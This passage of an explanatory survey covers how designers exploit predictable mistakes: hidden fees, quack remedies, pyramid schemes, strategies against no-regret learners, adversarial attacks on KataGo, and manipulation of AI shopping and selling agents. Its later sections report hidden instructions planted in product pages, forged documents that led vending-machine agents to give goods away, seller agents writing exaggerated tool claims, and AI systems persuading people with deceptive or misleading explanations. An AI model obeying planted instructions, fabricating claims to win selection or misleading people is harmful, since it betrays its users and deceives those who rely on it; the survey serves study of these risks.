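The leftover effect still matters for theories of interpretation because it may come from a change in people's prior beliefs. Musolff and colleagues suggest that an anecdote changes the prior by bringing similar companies to mind, and that after a correction people stop giving weight to the recommendation but keep the changed prior. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, a broker can't alter Pat's prior, and that prior limits how far any story can persuade him. Suppose a discredited anecdote left Pat's prior at 23% instead of 20%. His own model would then give a high year a probability of 36.5%, and the broker's best story could make him 63%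 confident in the fund, up from 57%.

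## How does a designer profit from a mistake it can predict?

A designer can profit from people's wrong model by leaving it in place and offering a price, product or contract that pays off when they act on it. For example, a hotel whose guests forget about parking charges can set its room rate with that in mind. A designer can exploit a learning algorithm's predictable error in the same way.

### Charges that some buyers overlook

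In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain how hidden charges can survive even when sellers compete and advertising is free. In a version of their main example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Extras such as parking and phone calls cost the hotel nothing, and guests who haven't planned ahead spend $40 on them. Guests who plan ahead can avoid these charges with $10 worth of trouble, for instance by taking taxis instead of renting a car. Half the guests overlook the extras when they book.

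The hotels earn an average of $20 per guest from extras, so competition pushes the room rate down to $80. Informed guests pay $80 and go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid the extras, while naive guests pay $120 in total.

Now suppose a rival hotel advertises the trick and offers free extras, which means it has to charge $100 to cover its costs. Guests who understand the advertisement can pay only $90 by staying at one of the other hotels and avoiding the extras, so the campaign helps them but wins the rival no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Mutual fund companies face the same problem. A company that convinced Pat that picking shares doesn't work would send him to an index fund, which earns fund companies very little.

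The hotels need to know only roughly how many guests are naive, not which ones. Naive guests would be better off if competing hotels could identify them, because the hotels would then cut these guests' room rate to $60, bringing their total bill to $100. Since the hotels can't, each naive guest overpays by $20. That money funds a $20 discount for an informed guest, who wastes half of it avoiding the extras. The hotels only break even. Where competition is weaker they make a profit, but in this theory it is no larger than with open prices.

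Informed guests put up with the hidden charges as long as the discount on the room is worth more than the $10 of trouble. The discount is $40 times the share of naive guests, so hidden charges survive if this share is above 25%:

| Share of naive guests | Room rate | Informed guests pay in all | Naive guests pay in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $70 | $80 | $110 |
| 50% | $80 | $90 | $120 |
| 30% | $88 | $98 | $128 |
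| 20% | $90, with extras openly priced at $10 | $100 | $100 |

Educating some guests raises the price for those who remain naive, until so few are left that hiding charges stops working. If all guests were rational, hotels would have to reveal their charges, as sellers do in theories of disclosure.

Experience can also end the trick if people learn quickly enough. Suppose each customer of a bank faces a $40 charge ten times and can avoid each charge with effort worth $10. If naive customers pay five times before they learn, hidden charges survive only if more than half of customers are naive at first. If they learn after paying twice, a rival could win customers by explaining the trick even if everyone is naive at first. But learning may not end the trick for good, because new customers keep arriving, people forget small charges, and sellers invent new charges.

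The field evidence that Gabaix and Laibson cite is old but suggests that many buyers are naive. In a 2003 study, only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer, although the ink used over a printer's life cost ten times as much as the printer. About half the respondents to a British survey published in 2000 said they had no idea what their bank charged for common services. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2005 that customers paid less in bank fees the longer they had held an account, as we would expect if they were learning. Buyers' ignorance alone doesn't prove that sellers hid anything, since some prices are hard to find out.

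### Treatments that work by luck

Other sellers profit from people who read too much into a single case. Ran Spiegler's *The Market for Quacks* (2006) shows how worthless treatments can sell at positive prices. Suppose half the people with an illness recover within a month whatever they do, and recovery is worth $100 to each. A patient hears about one past client of each healer and about one person who did nothing. She chooses the cheapest option that seems to have worked.

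A lone healer can charge the full $100. A patient buys if the healer's client recovered and the untreated person didn't, which happens a quarter of the time, so the healer earns an average of $25 per patient. With two healers, each wants to undercut the other, but prices don't fall to zero because some patients have heard a success story about only one of them and will pay him a high price. In equilibrium, each healer picks a price at random between $50 and $100, with an average of $69. Together they still earn an average of $25 per patient, and the patients gain nothing from it because they would have recovered just as often without treatment.

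The healers' combined earnings per patient are

$100 × number of healers × recovery rate × (1 − recovery rate)^(number of healers).

If only 10% of people recover, one healer earns $9 per patient, two earn a combined $16 and ten earn a combined $35. More competition can cost patients more because each new healer adds another chance that they hear about a lucky recovery. The combined earnings eventually fall, to less than $3 per patient with fifty healers.

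Competition helps buyers more when there are too many sellers for each to offer a different story. Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, describes firms that sell worthless forecasts of horse races to buyers who judge each firm by one past race. With ten horses and at most ten forecasters, each forecaster backs a different horse and charges the full value of a correct prediction. With twenty or more forecasters, every horse has at least two backing it, and the price falls to zero. But in a related model of health care, Szech finds an equilibrium in which welfare falls to zero as the number of firms grows.

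The healers need to know only that patients rely on anecdotes. No healer would gain by teaching patients to ask for more cases, because they would then stop buying from him too. A patient who compared a hundred treated people with a hundred untreated ones would see little difference. People seldom make that comparison, which may be one reason patent medicines sold well in the United States for about 150 years.

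### When a large sample doesn't help

Seeing more cases doesn't protect buyers who make the same mistake as the doves in the sanctions example. Spiegler gives the example of a dietary supplement that has no effect on health. Half of people are healthy, with or without it. A certain blood chemical is abnormal only in people who are ill and don't take the supplement. Buyers believe a lever narrative in which the supplement keeps the chemical normal and a normal level keeps them healthy.

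If nearly everyone takes the supplement, nearly everyone has a normal level, and about half of these people are healthy. Among the few who don't take it, only half have a normal level. Buyers therefore think that giving it up would cut their chance of good health from 50% to 25%. If good health is worth $100, a seller without competitors would earn the most by charging $25 and selling to everyone. Competition would lower the price, but people would keep taking a useless pill. As with sanctions, directly comparing the health of people who do and don't take it would expose the mistake, but buyers who believe their model see no reason to do so.

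### A worker who misunderstands her own job

An employer can use the same kind of mistake to get work done for a smaller bonus. In Schumacher and Thysen's *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations* (2022), a marketer decides whether to make cold calls. The calls raise sales by informing customers but also lower sales by damaging the firm's reputation, and the marketer overlooks the damage.

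Suppose the calls raise the chance of a good month by 30 percentage points through better information and lower it by 12 through the firm's reputation. The real effect is to raise the chance from 47% to 65%, but the marketer believes that without calls it would be only 35%. If the calls cost her $90 worth of effort, the bonus for a good month has to be at least

- $90 / 0.18 = $500 if she understands the effect of her calls
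- $90 / 0.30 = $300 if she overlooks the damage to the firm's reputation.

Whether the worker loses from her mistake depends on how the firm sets the rest of her wage. If she earns only the bonus, the firm pays her an average of $195 a month instead of $325, and she loses the difference. If the firm also sets a fixed wage that makes the job just as attractive as her next best one, she is no worse off for being mistaken. The firm still gains if she dislikes risk, because a smaller bonus makes her income steadier, so the firm has to compensate her less for the uncertainty.

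Schumacher and Thysen prove that a worker whose causal graph is perfect, in Eliaz and Spiegler's sense, never accepts a job that leaves her worse off than her next best option. Such a worker correctly predicts how often she will earn the bonus. A firm could do more harm to an overconfident worker, who expects too many good months and accepts too low a wage in bad ones.

The marketer always makes her calls and has a good month 65% of the time, just as she predicted, whereas the overconfident worker would notice that good months were rarer than she had expected. To discover her mistake, the marketer would have to stop calling for a while, and she thinks she would lose sales if she did. The contract doesn't make her suspicious either, because a $300 bonus is exactly what a firm that shared her beliefs would offer.

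The firm can profit this way only if it knows which side effect the marketer overlooks and whether that effect is good or bad. If cold calls improved the firm's reputation, she would underestimate their benefit and need a larger bonus, so the firm would gain by explaining their full effect. Employers therefore have a reason to correct the mistakes that cost them money, but not the others. Schumacher and Thysen's model has only one employer, but a rival who told the marketer about the damage would have to pay her a larger bonus to make the same calls.

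### The largest correlation an analyst can fake

An analyst can profit by knowing which checks an audience will skip. In *Cheating with Models*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2021) study an analyst who supplies the model but uses only genuine data. They assume that the audience notices if the model gets the average or spread of any single variable wrong, but doesn't check the correlations between variables.

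An earlier version of the paper, *Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (2019), shows where the limit of 0.5 in the salt and longevity example comes from. Suppose a company wants to link higher doses of its new drug to better ten-year survival. It picks a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, and estimates the correlation between dose and survival by multiplying the marker's correlation with each. If dose and survival are uncorrelated, the squares of the marker's two correlations add up to at most 1. Their product is largest when both are about 0.71, which gives a false correlation of 0.5.

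A chain with more intermediate variables allows a larger one. With *n* variables in total, the maximum is

[cos(θ / (n − 1))]^(n − 1),

where θ is the angle whose cosine is the true correlation. A true correlation of zero corresponds to 90 degrees. One intermediate variable divides this into two steps of 45 degrees, and each step is a correlation of 0.71. Two intermediate variables give a maximum of 0.65, and eight give 0.87. The analyst can even reverse the sign of a relationship, since one intermediate variable can turn a true correlation of −0.5 into a reported 0.25.

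Eliaz and colleagues tried this on World Health Organization data for 2009. Across countries, the correlation between urban population and men's deaths from liver cancer was 0.05. Using coal consumption as the intermediate variable raised the estimate to 0.43 and supplied a plausible story about pollution. The false correlations were modest when the analyst could choose from only ten intermediate variables, but came close to 0.5 when there were hundreds.

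Whoever acts on the misleading estimate is harmed by it. Where direct data exist, as they do for cities and liver cancer, a rival can expose the trick immediately by reporting the true correlation. With the new drug, people would discover the trick from experience only after ten years.

People who check every correlation can still be misled. In an example from *Causal Persuasion*, ability and social skills explain why people with MBAs earn more, and the degree itself adds nothing. A business school can point out how job experience is related to both the degree and pay, and so convince even a careful employee that an MBA raises pay. An employer who wanted to correct this belief would have to name every common cause of education and pay. However, nobody can convince such careful people that an effect is really the cause.

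### Recruits who expect too many recruits

Pyramid schemes exploit a mistake about other people's behaviour. In multilevel marketing, companies such as Avon and Amway sell through distributors, who can also earn from sales made by people they recruit. The industry had nearly 117 million distributors worldwide in 2017. A pure pyramid scheme has no product of value and sells only the right to recruit others. Antler (2023), in *Multilevel marketing*, asks which payment rules make such a scheme possible.

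The designer's recruits know the average rate at which people agree to join over the scheme's life, but they overlook that recruiting gets harder over time. Late joiners therefore overestimate how many people they will recruit.

This mistake isn't enough to sustain a scheme that pays only for direct recruits. Suppose 100 people each buy a $100 licence. The organiser must have sold at least one of them, so the participants sold at most 99, or fewer than one each. The commission on a sale can't be more than $100, or people would invent recruits to collect it. Somebody who knew these averages would expect to earn back less than the price of the licence. If the scheme also pays for the people those recruits bring in, a participant overestimates both how many people they will recruit and how many their recruits will bring in. Together, these errors can make buying a licence look worthwhile.

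A pyramid scheme therefore needs a licence fee and commissions on at least two levels of recruits. Antler finds that a company facing rational recruits would never charge a licence fee or pay for recruitment. It would pay distributors for their own sales of the product and for their recruits' sales. A company facing mistaken recruits would do the same if demand for its product were high, but would switch to fees and recruitment commissions if demand were low. More than 90% of the industry pays on several levels, so doing so isn't enough to identify a scam.

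The participants as a group pay for the scheme, and late joiners have the worst prospects. Each person joins only once, so experience comes too late to help them. Education would prevent this, since rational people don't buy the licences, but neither the organiser nor distributors who are still recruiting would want to provide it. Antler doesn't model competing organisers. He finds that banning licence fees and recruitment commissions could end distributors' losses without closing any business that could survive with rational participants. In practice such schemes can grow large. Fortune Hi-Tech Marketing, which American regulators took to court, recruited more than 100,000 distributors in the United States and Canada.

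### Mistakes or preferences?

Some economists object that people who seem to be making these mistakes may be getting what they want. Hotel guests may like room service enough to pay for it, and patients may value a healer's attention. Sales figures alone may not show whether a seller is exploiting buyers or serving them.

Spiegler (2011), in *But Can't We Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?*, uses his market for quacks to answer this objection. He argues that models with fully rational buyers may seem to reproduce the same behaviour, but tend to need unjustified extra assumptions. For example, a patient would have to gain a taste for a particular healer whenever she heard that one of his clients had recovered, and lose it whenever she heard that one hadn't.

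Some of the field evidence fits either view. Gabaix and Laibson cite studies in which buyers of refrigerators and other appliances paid far more attention to the shop price than to the cost of electricity. The buyers may have overlooked the running costs, or cared more about money now than money later.

Experiments that change only what buyers notice are more informative. Choi and colleagues found in 2005 that MBA students avoided high-fee mutual funds only when the researchers pointed out the fees. Students who knowingly preferred the expensive funds would have had no reason to switch. Repeated purchases can also help. Bank customers who had just paid a fee should be more likely than others to pay again if they valued the service, whereas they should be less likely to if they had overlooked the fee. Gabaix and Laibson read the bank data as evidence that customers learn to avoid fees after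 paying them.

The evidence on workers is less direct. Schumacher and Thysen cite a 2013 study of large Indian textile factories, whose managers didn't believe that basic practices such as inventory control would raise productivity. They changed their minds only after a long period of consulting showed that the practices worked. This looks more like a mistake than a preference, and the managers made it despite years of experience, but nobody had designed a contract to profit from it.

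## What can an opponent extract from a learning algorithm or an AI agent?

An opponent who knows how a learning algorithm works can sometimes earn more from it than from a perfectly rational player. Many common algorithms favour whichever choice has done best so far, so an opponent can build up a good record for one choice and then profit while the algorithm keeps making it. AI agents that trade through language are also vulnerable because they often have to rely on sellers' descriptions, and sellers gain from writing false ones.

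### Regret and the value of moving first

Suppose a program plays the same game for 1,000 rounds. Its *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. If that action would have earned $600 and the program earned $590, its regret is $10, or one cent per round. A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm whose average regret per round approaches zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. A 2015 study by Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers' bids on Bing were largely consistent with no-regret learning.

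The usual benchmark for the opponent is the *Stackelberg value*, the most a player can earn per round by announcing a possibly random strategy and letting a rational other player choose the best reply. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that under mild conditions an opponent can earn about this much from any no-regret learner. The opponent only has to play nearly the same strategy in every round until the learner settles on the best reply.

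### Free at first, expensive later

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) found in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* that a seller can earn more by changing its prices over time than by keeping them fixed. In a version of their example, a seller offers one advertising slot in each of 1,200 rounds. The slot is worth $1 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $2 in a quarter and $4 in a quarter. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most $1 per round on average, or $1,200 in total.

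Suppose the seller instead gives the slot away for 600 rounds and then charges $4. For each possible value of the slot, the buyer's algorithm keeps a running total of what bidding would have earned so far, and it bids as long as that total is positive:

| Value of the slot | Running total after the free rounds | Change per round at $4 | When the buyer stops bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $600 | −$3 | After round 800 |
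| $2 | $1,200 | −$2 | Only at the end |
| $4 | $2,400 | $0 | Never |

The buyer pays $4 in each of the 200 rounds after the free period and in about half of the last 400. The seller collects $1,600, a third more than with a fixed price.

The seller can take almost all of the slot's value, which averages $2 per round here, by offering a larger menu of bids. The seller doesn't need to know how often each value occurs, but this works only if the buyer sometimes bids more than the slot is worth. If the buyer never does, the seller can still earn about $1.17 per round by accepting only $2 bids for the first third of the rounds and both $1 and $2 bids after that.

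Braverman and colleagues point out that a buyer who pays $4 for a $1 slot has no way of knowing whether the high prices are the new norm or an anomaly, although the purchase looks foolish to anyone who knows the seller's plan.

### Leading a learner through three phases

Deng and colleagues found the same weakness in games with no private information. In this version of their example, each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's:

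| Opponent's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but a rational learner who expected Bottom would play Middle. Right is the learner's best reply only if the opponent plays Top at least half the time, which would give the opponent an average payoff of zero or less. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

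Now suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. Over 1,000 rounds, the opponent plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second:

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner plays | Totals for Left, Middle and Right at the end | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

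The opponent averages 0.9 per round. The learner earns zero overall, and since no single action would have earned more, it has no regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that real algorithms of this kind move gradually from one action to the next instead of switching at once. In a long game, this makes little difference to the result.

By round 900, the opponent has played Bottom 400 times in a row. But it has played Top in 56% of all rounds, and Right is the best reply to someone who plays Top 56% of the time at random. The learner treats every past round as an equally good guide to the next one. In effect, it cannot consider an opponent who changes strategy halfway through, just as Esponda and Pouzo's learner could not consider the coin's true chance of heads. The algorithm's no-regret guarantee still holds, but that only means it will do about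 as well as the best fixed action, and every fixed action does badly here.

### A stronger guarantee

*Swap regret* is a stricter measure. For each action, it counts how much more the learner could have earned by playing something else only in the rounds when it played that action. In the example, the learner played Right 450 times, and Middle would have earned it 450 more in those rounds. A *no-swap-regret* learner keeps its average swap regret close to zero, so it would soon have moved from Right to Middle, and the opponent would have started losing 2 per round.

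Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be close to the best reply to the opponent's average play, or swap regret would be large. The opponent therefore earns at most about what it could have earned by announcing that average play in advance. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that if an algorithm doesn't guarantee low swap regret, an opponent can exploit it in some game.

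The protection can be slow to take effect. In one of Hartline's examples, the learner can give the opponent a payoff of 1 while losing only 0.01 itself. If the learner's average swap regret is 0.005, the opponent could then earn 0.5 per round above the Stackelberg value.

A learner with private information needs an even stronger guarantee. In the advertising example, the buyer with a $2 slot would have done better to copy what it did with a $1 slot and stop bidding after round 800. Braverman and colleagues design an algorithm that makes such comparisons, and prove that the seller's best plan against it is to set a fixed price. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) identifies the exact condition that prevents exploitation in a wider class of games.

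Several learners facing one opponent may also be vulnerable, even if each has no swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sellers whose pricing algorithms compete on a marketplace while its owner adjusts the rules to take as much of their profit as possible. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that jointly protect the sellers without sharing any private randomness, but these have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which can take impractically long in large games. They also prove that no fast algorithms can do this in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Having several learners can also hurt the opponent. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a case in which an opponent facing two no-regret learners earns less than the Stackelberg value.

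### How hard is it to find the best plan?

An opponent who knows the learner's algorithm may still be unable to work out how best to exploit it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, study learners that rarely play an action whose total past payoff is far below another's. They prove that unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best plan. Their proof uses games with many actions, in which planning well requires solving a hard problem about networks. The result gives learners little protection in small games like the one above, where a plan with a single switch is enough to exploit them.

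By contrast, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the opponent can come close to the best plan just by replying optimally to the learner's current strategy in every round. But the opponent earns little extra, because the learner's regret limits the extra earnings, and average regret goes to zero.

An opponent who has to discover a good strategy through play may need many rounds to do so. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), the number of rounds needed to get close to the Stackelberg value against some learners that follow past averages grows exponentially with the number of actions. Far fewer rounds are needed against no-swap-regret learners. So the learners that are easiest to exploit in theory can be hard to exploit for an opponent who starts with little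 information.

### Signals that change their meaning

A persuader can do the same by changing what its messages mean. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies a sender who observes the facts and a receiver who learns from experience how to respond to each message.

In a version of their example, a forecaster knows whether a price will rise or fall, each equally likely, and sends a trader a red or green signal. The trader can buy, sell or sit out. Buying earns $1 before a rise and loses $1 before a fall. Selling earns 10 cents before a fall and loses $1 before a rise. The forecaster gains $2 when the trader sits out a rise, loses $2 when he sits out a fall, and otherwise gets nothing. If the signals kept a fixed meaning and the trader understood it, the forecaster could earn no more than zero.

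For the first 500 of 1,000 rounds, red means a fall and green means a rise. The trader's algorithm learns to sell on red and buy on green. Then the forecaster swaps the meanings. After about 25 more red signals, the profit from selling on red is gone, but buying on red still shows a large loss from the first half. So the trader sits out the next 225 rises, and the forecaster earns about $450. Meanwhile, the trader keeps buying on green until he has lost his earlier profits from doing so. He ends with nothing, but would have earned about $550 if the signals had kept their meanings.

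The forecaster changed the likelihoods while the trader's algorithm kept averaging over both halves of the record. A trader with no swap regret for each signal would have adjusted to the change. Lin and Chen prove that a sender facing such a receiver can't beat the optimal payoff in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory by more than a vanishing amount, even if the sender knows the receiver's algorithm.

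They also find that a sender can get close to that payoff against any receiver that has no regret for each signal. Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, this sender doesn't need a law that forces him to report every result, because the learner works out what each signal means from the sender's track record.

### A contract that stops paying

Employers can exploit a learning worker in a similar way. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, restated here in dollars. In each round, a successful project is worth $600 to the employer. The worker can do nothing, make a moderate effort that costs him $100 and succeeds half the time, or make a full effort that costs $300 and always succeeds. With a fixed bonus, the employer can earn at most $200 per round.

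Now suppose the employer pays slightly more than $400 per success for 500 rounds and then nothing for another 500. At first the worker makes a full effort and gains about $100 per round, while the employer gains about $200. When the bonus stops, the total for full effort quickly falls behind the total for moderate effort, which still stands at about $50,000 from the first half. Moderate effort loses only $100 per round, so the worker switches to it and continues until the end. The employer gets $300 of free work per round in the second half and averages $250 per round overall, while the worker ends with roughly nothing.

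For projects that either succeed or fail, Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the best plan is always to offer one fixed contract for a while and then switch to offering no pay. In some cases, both sides earn more than they would under the best fixed contract, so a worker can benefit from using the exploitable algorithm.

The employer has to know when the relationship will end. If it lasted longer than 1,000 rounds, the worker would stop making any effort. When the range of possible end dates is wide enough, no plan can guarantee the employer more than a slight advantage over the best fixed contract.

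### A wrong judgement in Go

Opponents can also exploit neural networks far more sophisticated than these algorithms. KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go, learned to judge positions mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat it. Its most successful method was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly judged to be safe. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

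KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions, but the weakness remained. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different kind of network. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

This is a clear case of a wrong belief, since nobody can give a Go program instructions. The error probably persisted because KataGo's games against itself rarely produced the positions that would have exposed it. Errors can persist in a Berk–Nash equilibrium in the same way.

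### Sellers that write for AI buyers

Language-model agents now choose tools and products for their users, and a seller can manipulate them in two ways. The seller can plant an instruction in a product page, such as hidden text telling the agent to pick that product. An agent that complies is obeying the seller instead of its user, whatever it believes about the product. The seller can also make a false claim. An agent that believes the claim still does what its user asked, but it chooses badly.

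In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied false claims without any planted instructions. They set up two markets, each with ten real data-collection tools. The tools in one market collected data from Amazon, and those in the other from Instagram. They first ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 facts, such as price or number of followers, it returned for each. An AI agent then wrote each tool's description, and other AI agents read the descriptions and chose a tool for each of 360 questions.

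Each seller agent saw a real sample of its own tool's output, all the current tool descriptions, and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only stated goal was to be selected more often, and its instructions did not mention exaggeration or honesty. All five models that Tang and colleagues used as sellers wrote descriptions that advertised more and more facts, including some that the tools usually failed to return.

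With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers succeeded about as often as before. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average description of an Amazon tool ended up with 4.7 claims that the seller's own sample contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. Its sellers also copied one another's wording until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart:

| Market | Buyers' success at the start | Success at the end, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as seller | Success from choosing at random |
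|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 89% | About 30% | 28% |
| Instagram | 77% | 40% | 35% |

The buyers increasingly picked tools by their position in the list. When every seller makes the same claims, buyers learn nothing from them, which resembles cheap talk between parties whose interests are too far apart.

Real buyers may be better protected than those in the experiment. Tang and colleagues hid sellers' names, prices and usage figures. They also put each question to a buyer in a new session and never showed it whether the chosen tool worked, so buyers couldn't learn which sellers to distrust. But the experiment isolates the effect of the descriptions well, and the buyers were Claude Code and Codex, two widely used commercial agents.

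A seller that knows how a buyer chooses may not need to make a false claim. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for customers deal with agents for restaurants and building contractors. All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as better quality. A business could exploit this by quickly sending a truthful but mediocre offer.

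*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures such influences in dollars. It adds a marketing cue to one of two products and raises that product's price until the AI shopper chooses it only half the time. If the shopper is indifferent at $10 without the cue and at $12 with it, the cue is worth $2 to the seller. Which cues worked varied by model. One model, Jev, resisted most cues but responded to the strongest claims about a product's popularity. This response can be reasonable, since popularity can be evidence of quality, but it is a mistake if the claim is false or the shopper gives it too much weight.

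### False stories told to a shopkeeper

AI agents have also made expensive mistakes as sellers. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes and giving some products away, including a tungsten cube. The shop lost money. Much of this looks more like overeagerness to please than a false belief, because the agent could see what its products cost.

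A later trial at the *Wall Street Journal* involved more outright deception. Journalists gave the agents that ran a vending machine forged documents about the company's purpose and its board's decisions, and the agents ended up giving products away. The agents followed the orders because they believed the documents, and the orders would have been legitimate if the documents had been real. So besides learning to ignore instructions from strangers, the agents needed a way to check who had the authority to give orders.

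### Language models as receivers of designed information

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses the theory of persuasion to train AI systems as senders. Language models acting as senders tried to move another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, towards a given position on topics taken from online debates. Stronger senders gained more support. A small sender trained by trial and error did about as well as much larger models, and its skill carried over to receivers it had not trained against.

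Forty-five people reviewed 149 conversations, and their ratings suggested that the receiver's beliefs usually moved in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. But the receiver was a small model that is now well behind the best, and debate topics often have no agreed answer to measure mistakes against.

The senders' gains also don't prove that they exploited anything, since Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor gains even when the judge reasons correctly. To find out whether a language model is easier to mislead than this judge, researchers would have to give it questions with known answers and known starting odds, and check whether a sender can shift its average belief away from those odds.

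## When do AI explanations and stories leave people with wrong models?

AI explanations mislead people most reliably when the AI argues for something false and readers cannot quickly check it. In the examples so far, AI buyers and shopkeepers were misled, but AI systems also give explanations to people, such as when an AI assesses a news story, reports on its own work or argues for a political candidate.

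Suppose Pat discusses the mutual fund with a chatbot that works for the broker. The chatbot could persuade him in several ways:

- It could make a false claim, such as inventing a high return.
- It could select facts, mentioning last year's high return but not the two low ones before it.
- It could give him the full record with a misleading reading, such as the story that every good fund has high years and few bad ones do.

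Only the misleading reading is model persuasion in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's sense, because their persuader neither adds nor hides data. Most experiments on AI persuasion let the AI use all of these methods at once, so their results are weaker evidence about supplied models than they seem.

### Explanations of news headlines

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,192 Americans each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also saw explanations by GPT-3, a model many generations behind today's.

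A wrong verdict from the AI, without an explanation, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. So the AI reduced belief in true headlines more than it increased belief in false ones, and most of the change in both cases came from the verdict.

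Barron and Fries's advisers, by contrast, gained nothing on average from explaining their claims. This may be because their investors could compare each explanation with a company's record, while people reading a headline usually had nothing to compare it with.

Participants also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because deceptive explanations are more novel or emotional. If participants' first ratings were mostly right, there was also less for honest explanations to correct.

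People who did better on a test of careful reasoning were no less affected by wrong verdicts on headlines, with or without explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. However, the experiment didn't test their knowledge, and they rated it only after judging the headline, so a convincing explanation might have made them feel well informed.

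People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when a deceptive explanation didn't support its conclusion than when it did. There was no sign that bad logic protected anyone when the headline was true. These results make sense if people can notice a gap in an argument but can't tell whether its facts are right.

One of the published trivia examples has its labels reversed. "The black box in a plane is black" is labeled true, and the explanation that black boxes are bright orange is labeled deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange. The results above are for headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them directly, but it raises doubts about how carefully the researchers checked their material.

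The experiment didn't test misleading readings of true facts separately, because every deceptive explanation came with a false verdict. The closest evidence is its result on logic, which shows that people sometimes reject an explanation because of how it connects the facts to the conclusion.

### Misleading people with true statements

*Paltering* means using true statements to create a false impression. When AI systems are free to lie, they seldom palter without also lying. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI and human persuaders tried to convince people of an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. AI persuaders made false statements in 51% of their conversations and true but misleading statements in 37%. Human persuaders made them in 49% and 25%, respectively. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading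 statements without any false ones.

Judges also agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, so the figures for misleading statements are less certain than those for false ones.

An AI that is barred from lying may still mislead people with true claims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an advocate for conspiracy theories. When restricted to true claims, GPT-4o still found largely effective ways to mislead people. Across the experiments, the AI's arguments made people believe the theories more, but didn't make them more willing to share the theories on social media.

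This is the closest test so far of how a misleading interpretation of true data affects people. But the AI also chose which facts to mention, and participants may not have known them beforehand. Someone could come to believe a conspiracy theory because the AI left out the facts against it, even if she correctly interpreted everything she heard. To separate the effect of the interpretation from the effect of choosing the facts, an experiment would have to give everyone the same complete set of facts and let the AI supply only the interpretation.

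A fact-checker who checks each claim in such a conversation will find no errors. The benchmark *JANUS* (2026) therefore looks for distortion in messages that language models write from factual statements when they have a goal to promote. It builds on older studies that found that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers can change how people interpret the same information.

### Answers that win approval

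AI developers can also unintentionally train models to give misleading explanations. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rate highly. If the raters can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, the model can get higher ratings by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate.

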